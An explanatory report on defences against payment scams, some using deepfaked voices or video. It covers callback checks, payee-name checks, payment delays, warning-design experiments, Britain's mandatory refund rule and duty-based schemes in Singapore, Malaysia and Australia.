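Suppose a finance employee joins a video meeting in which the chief financial officer (CFO) asks them to send $2 million to a new account that afternoon. The employee should leave the meeting, call the CFO on the number in the company directory and read back the amount and account details. A colleague who was not in the meeting should then check the recipient separately before approving the payment. The Arup employee contacted head office only after he had sent the money.

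A ten-minute call to verify a payment request costs about $6 at the average American wage. Even if only one request in 100,000 were fraudulent and calls caught 80% of the frauds, each call would save an average of $16. The main obstacle is that employees don't like to question a senior executive.

In computer security, "zero trust" means that a network checks every request, even one from inside the company. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) proposes extending this approach to voices and faces, so that nobody acts on a sensitive request merely because they recognise the person making it. An employee asked by an executive to make a payment could call the executive back, or send a prompt to the executive's phone and pay only if the executive approves it there.

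Xavier also wants executives to follow the same rules and to tell staff that they expect to be checked. This may be the most useful part of the proposal. If a company requires a callback for every transfer above a certain amount, an employee who makes one isn't accusing anyone of lying. The rule should also cover any payment to a new account, however small.

The proposal is untested, and companies that applied it to every conversation would create the fatigue this theory predicts. Xavier gives the example of "MFA fatigue", in which criminals send so many login prompts that the user finally approves one. The paper recommends starting with the riskiest cases, such as payments to suppliers. That would keep checks few enough for people to take each one seriously.

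### Whether checking habits protect people

There is little evidence that checking habits protect people, even though callbacks make sense in principle. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) surveyed 31 professionals, nearly all from Nigeria and most living in Britain or the United States. They said what they do first when a suspicious message seems to come from a relative or friend, and Oluwasanya graded their answers by effort. In an analysis of 25 respondents, each step up in effort was associated with a score 0.67 standard deviations lower on a "vulnerability index" (*p* < 0.001).

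However, this result was partly built into Oluwasanya's index, which combined worry about scams, recent targeting by scammers, low confidence in recognising AI content and low verification effort. Someone who reported more effort got a lower score by definition. Targeting and confidence, the other two strong predictors in the analysis, have the same problem because they are also part of the index. The survey had no question about whether anyone had lost money.

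Even with a separate measure of losses, this correlational study could show only which habits and experiences tend to occur together. People who check carefully may be cautious in other ways that protect them, or may have started checking after a scam. The sample was also small and came from the author's friends, colleagues and their contacts. Oluwasanya found no significant link between the index and sending money home, but 25 people are too few to rule out a link.

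### Payee-name checks and payment delays

Banks can interrupt a scam without knowing whether a voice was fake, because they see the payment. One method is to compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and show a warning if they differ. In Britain, this check is called Confirmation of Payee. It now covers about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the main system for instant bank transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

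Name checks require nothing extra from the customer when the names match. But criminals can use an account in a plausible name, or explain a mismatch by saying that the company's accountant collects its payments. Frontier Economics, a consulting firm, did not isolate the effect of name checks on losses. Most large banks had introduced them before its data began in 2023.

A delay gives the customer time to call back or talk to someone. This matters because more than half of British victims paid within 30 minutes, according to *Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection* (Udinmwen, 2026). Since 30 October 2024, British law has let payment firms hold suspicious transfers for longer. In Singapore, banks must block a payment or hold it for at least 24 hours when money is rapidly draining from an account, according to the central bank's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions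 On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (MAS, 2026).

Delays should help most against scams that depend on urgency, and are less likely to end a deception that has lasted for months. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening, according to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade association. In such cases, specialist staff at the bank may have to talk to the customer to "break the spell", as some firms described it to Frontier Economics.

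### Warnings and abandoned payments

The best evidence on warnings comes from Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), which gives preliminary results for 8,606 British adults. Each decided whether to make three imaginary payments in a banking app, for a kitchen invoice, a second-hand laptop and a tax bill. One was fraudulent. Participants earned a little real money for making genuine payments and lost some for making the fraudulent one or cancelling genuine ones.

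The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the app. Some versions had extra buttons to cancel the payment, postpone it or call the bank. Others showed warnings only when the software rated a payment as risky. The last column in the table gives an estimate of *d′*, the measure of discernment used earlier, based on the average percentages.

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments made | Approximate *d′* |
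|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app with standard warnings | 22% | 57% | 0.95 |
| Added text about the possible loss | 18% | 51% | 0.94 |
| Extra buttons | 10% | 43% | 1.11 |
| Warnings only on risky payments | 23% | 65% | 1.12 |
| Warnings only on risky payments, plus extra buttons | 4% | 50% | 1.75 |

The added text made people more suspicious but no better at telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones. The extra buttons alone prevented many frauds, but mostly by making people cancel more payments of both kinds. Combining the buttons with selective warnings made people better at telling the two apart, although genuine payments still fell by seven percentage points.

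Some of that improvement came from the software, which had already identified the risky payments. For some participants it made no mistakes, which no real bank could match. MAS acknowledges that a substantial number of the payments banks flag are legitimate. The experiment may also exaggerate the harm to genuine payments, because some of them looked suspicious, and even users of the ordinary app cancelled 43%.

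The researchers also tested for desensitisation. The text about possible losses worked less well when the fraud came in the third payment, but the other designs showed no such decline. This fits the research on habituation and suggests that giving people an easy way to stop a payment may stay effective for longer than adding more advice. *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail*, published by The Paypers, reports a poll which found that two-thirds of 2,000 British adults ignored their bank's warnings, but Tunic Pay commissioned the poll and has a commercial interest in alternatives to those warnings.

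Interrupting payments more broadly would mostly affect honest customers. In 2023, scams took about £181 of every £1 million that people sent over Faster Payments. If a bank's software stopped half of that money but also held 0.5% of genuine payments by value, it would delay about £5,000 of genuine payments for every £90 of fraud it stopped.

### Britain's mandatory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which criminals trick people into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half of the refund, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. Firms can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was not careful enough, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

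The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also excludes card payments, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

Supporters of such rules argue that banks can check payments more easily than their customers can, but have little reason to unless they bear the loss themselves. Before the rule, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had opened the criminal's account. Many sending banks had joined a voluntary refund scheme. Its members returned 68% of the money lost in 2023, compared with 17% for banks outside it.

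Payment firms responded to the rule. One that had not been part of the voluntary scheme told Frontier Economics that its chief executive led a review of its defences. It added software for scoring payments, holds on risky transfers and closer monitoring of incoming money, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Monitoring incoming money is especially useful for reducing fatigue, because customers have nothing to check if a bank shuts a criminal's account before they pay into it.

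Frontier Economics, which carried out the evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator, estimated that the value of scams over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, from the 2023 level. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%, but because there was less fraud, the total firms refunded did not change.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher refund rate, 88%, for the 18 months to March 2026. That figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, whereas the 65% figure includes them. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms keep records differently.

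### How much of the fall was due to the rule

The rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics relied partly on differences between firms. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud in 2023 cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. These results would make sense if the firms with the most to lose did the most to reduce fraud. But some of the firms with the highest rates may have had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway.

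UK Finance disputes that refunds are stopping fraud. It counted 19% more APP fraud in 2025 than in 2024. Its figure differs from Frontier Economics's mainly because UK Finance dates a scam to when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it to when the victim paid. If someone paid into a fake investment in early 2024 and found out in mid-2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025.

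Frontier Economics' method is better for judging a rule that began on a particular date, but its estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams may take an average of 18 months to come to light, so it is too early to say whether the rule has reduced them.

Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimated firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If slow-to-report scams fell at the same rate and the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the net result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. The evaluators think the true figure is higher because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

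These figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The rule applies whether the criminal used a cloned voice, a stolen photograph or an ordinary text message, so victims don't have to prove which it was.

### Rules based on duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, gives banks, some payment companies and mobile operators specific duties (Allen & Gledhill, 2024). Firms that breach a duty are expected to compensate the victim, starting with the bank, according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Coverage of Shared Responsibility Framework Against Phishing Scams* (2023). If every firm has met its duties, the customer has no claim under the framework.

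The framework covers unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, such as when a criminal uses stolen login details. But in the first half of 2025, victims made or authorised the transfer themselves in 79% of Singapore's scam cases, according to MAS. Chris Banks (2026), in *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*, puts the share at over 80% for the first half of 2026. The framework would therefore not cover most victims of a fake voice or video call who send the money themselves.

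In June 2026, a Singapore tribunal dismissed a card phishing victim's claim to recover S$3,456 from his bank. It decided that sharing card details or a one-time passcode was not gross negligence, but that ignoring the bank's repeated alerts was, as Toh (2026) reports in *Phishing scam victim's bank claim dismissed*. It may be reasonable to expect people to read such alerts, but if people tire of frequent alerts and stop noticing them, a bank could reduce its liability by sending more, even if they protect nobody.

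Malaysia has a similar rule for electronic wallets. Providers that failed to put the central bank's safeguards in place must compensate scam victims in full within seven working days, according to The Star's *Negligent e-wallet providers must compensate scam victims within seven working days* (2026).

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, also relies on duties, but it can cover digital platforms as well as banks and phone companies. The government can require these platforms, where many scams begin, to take reasonable steps against scams. Firms that break the rules face large fines and may have to compensate victims, but refunds are not automatic. The Act leaves much of the detail to codes for each industry, so it is too early to compare its results with Britain's.

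Firms given a list of duties know what to do, but have little financial reason to do more. The British rule encourages banks to look for any method that works, although it doesn't cover social media or phone companies. UK Finance complains that only banks refund victims when most scams start elsewhere. It has an interest in sharing the cost, but its point is sound because a platform that removes a fake advert can prevent losses at dozens of banks.

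### Whether refunds make customers careless

There is little sign in Britain so far that people take less care when they expect their bank to refund them, although critics worry that they will. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the 18 months to March 2026, and the share fell to 2% in the last quarter. In the regulator's survey, refunded victims said they were more vigilant afterwards, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*.

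Banks told Frontier Economics that they found it hard to reject claims even when they thought the customer had been careless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers were careful. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. The policy can't have made the others less careful, but it could as more people learn about it.

Refunds may help preserve trust in banks. In a survey reported in the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, 42% of fraud victims said their trust in their bank had increased, as did about half of those who got their money back. Yet 49% of victims said they trusted other people less. These changes are self-reported, but they suggest that getting the money back doesn't fully repair the damage.

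### Whether firms block honest customers

A bank that refunds fraud losses but doesn't compensate customers for delays has a reason to interrupt too many payments. It may delay hundreds of genuine payments to avoid a £200 refund if few customers complain or leave.

British firms added obstacles to payments. One told Frontier Economics that it had frozen more payments than ever before, and another worried about delaying companies' wage payments. When one firm started asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop directly from their bank account, the share who completed such payments reportedly fell by about ten percentage points.

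Nobody knows how common these problems are, because firms did not provide comparable figures on how many genuine payments they stopped. The ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the first year. A large effect on payments overall is therefore unlikely, but a few people could still have suffered badly. One consumer group described how frozen accounts harmed vulnerable people, including a woman with limited mobility who depended on online banking.

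A Singapore law passed in September 2026 raises the same problem by letting police order banks and phone companies to disable accounts linked to scams. Members of Parliament raised concerns that innocent people could lose access to their money, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). Firms could show whether these concerns are justified by publishing how many payments and accounts they block, how many of those were genuine and how long customers wait to regain access.
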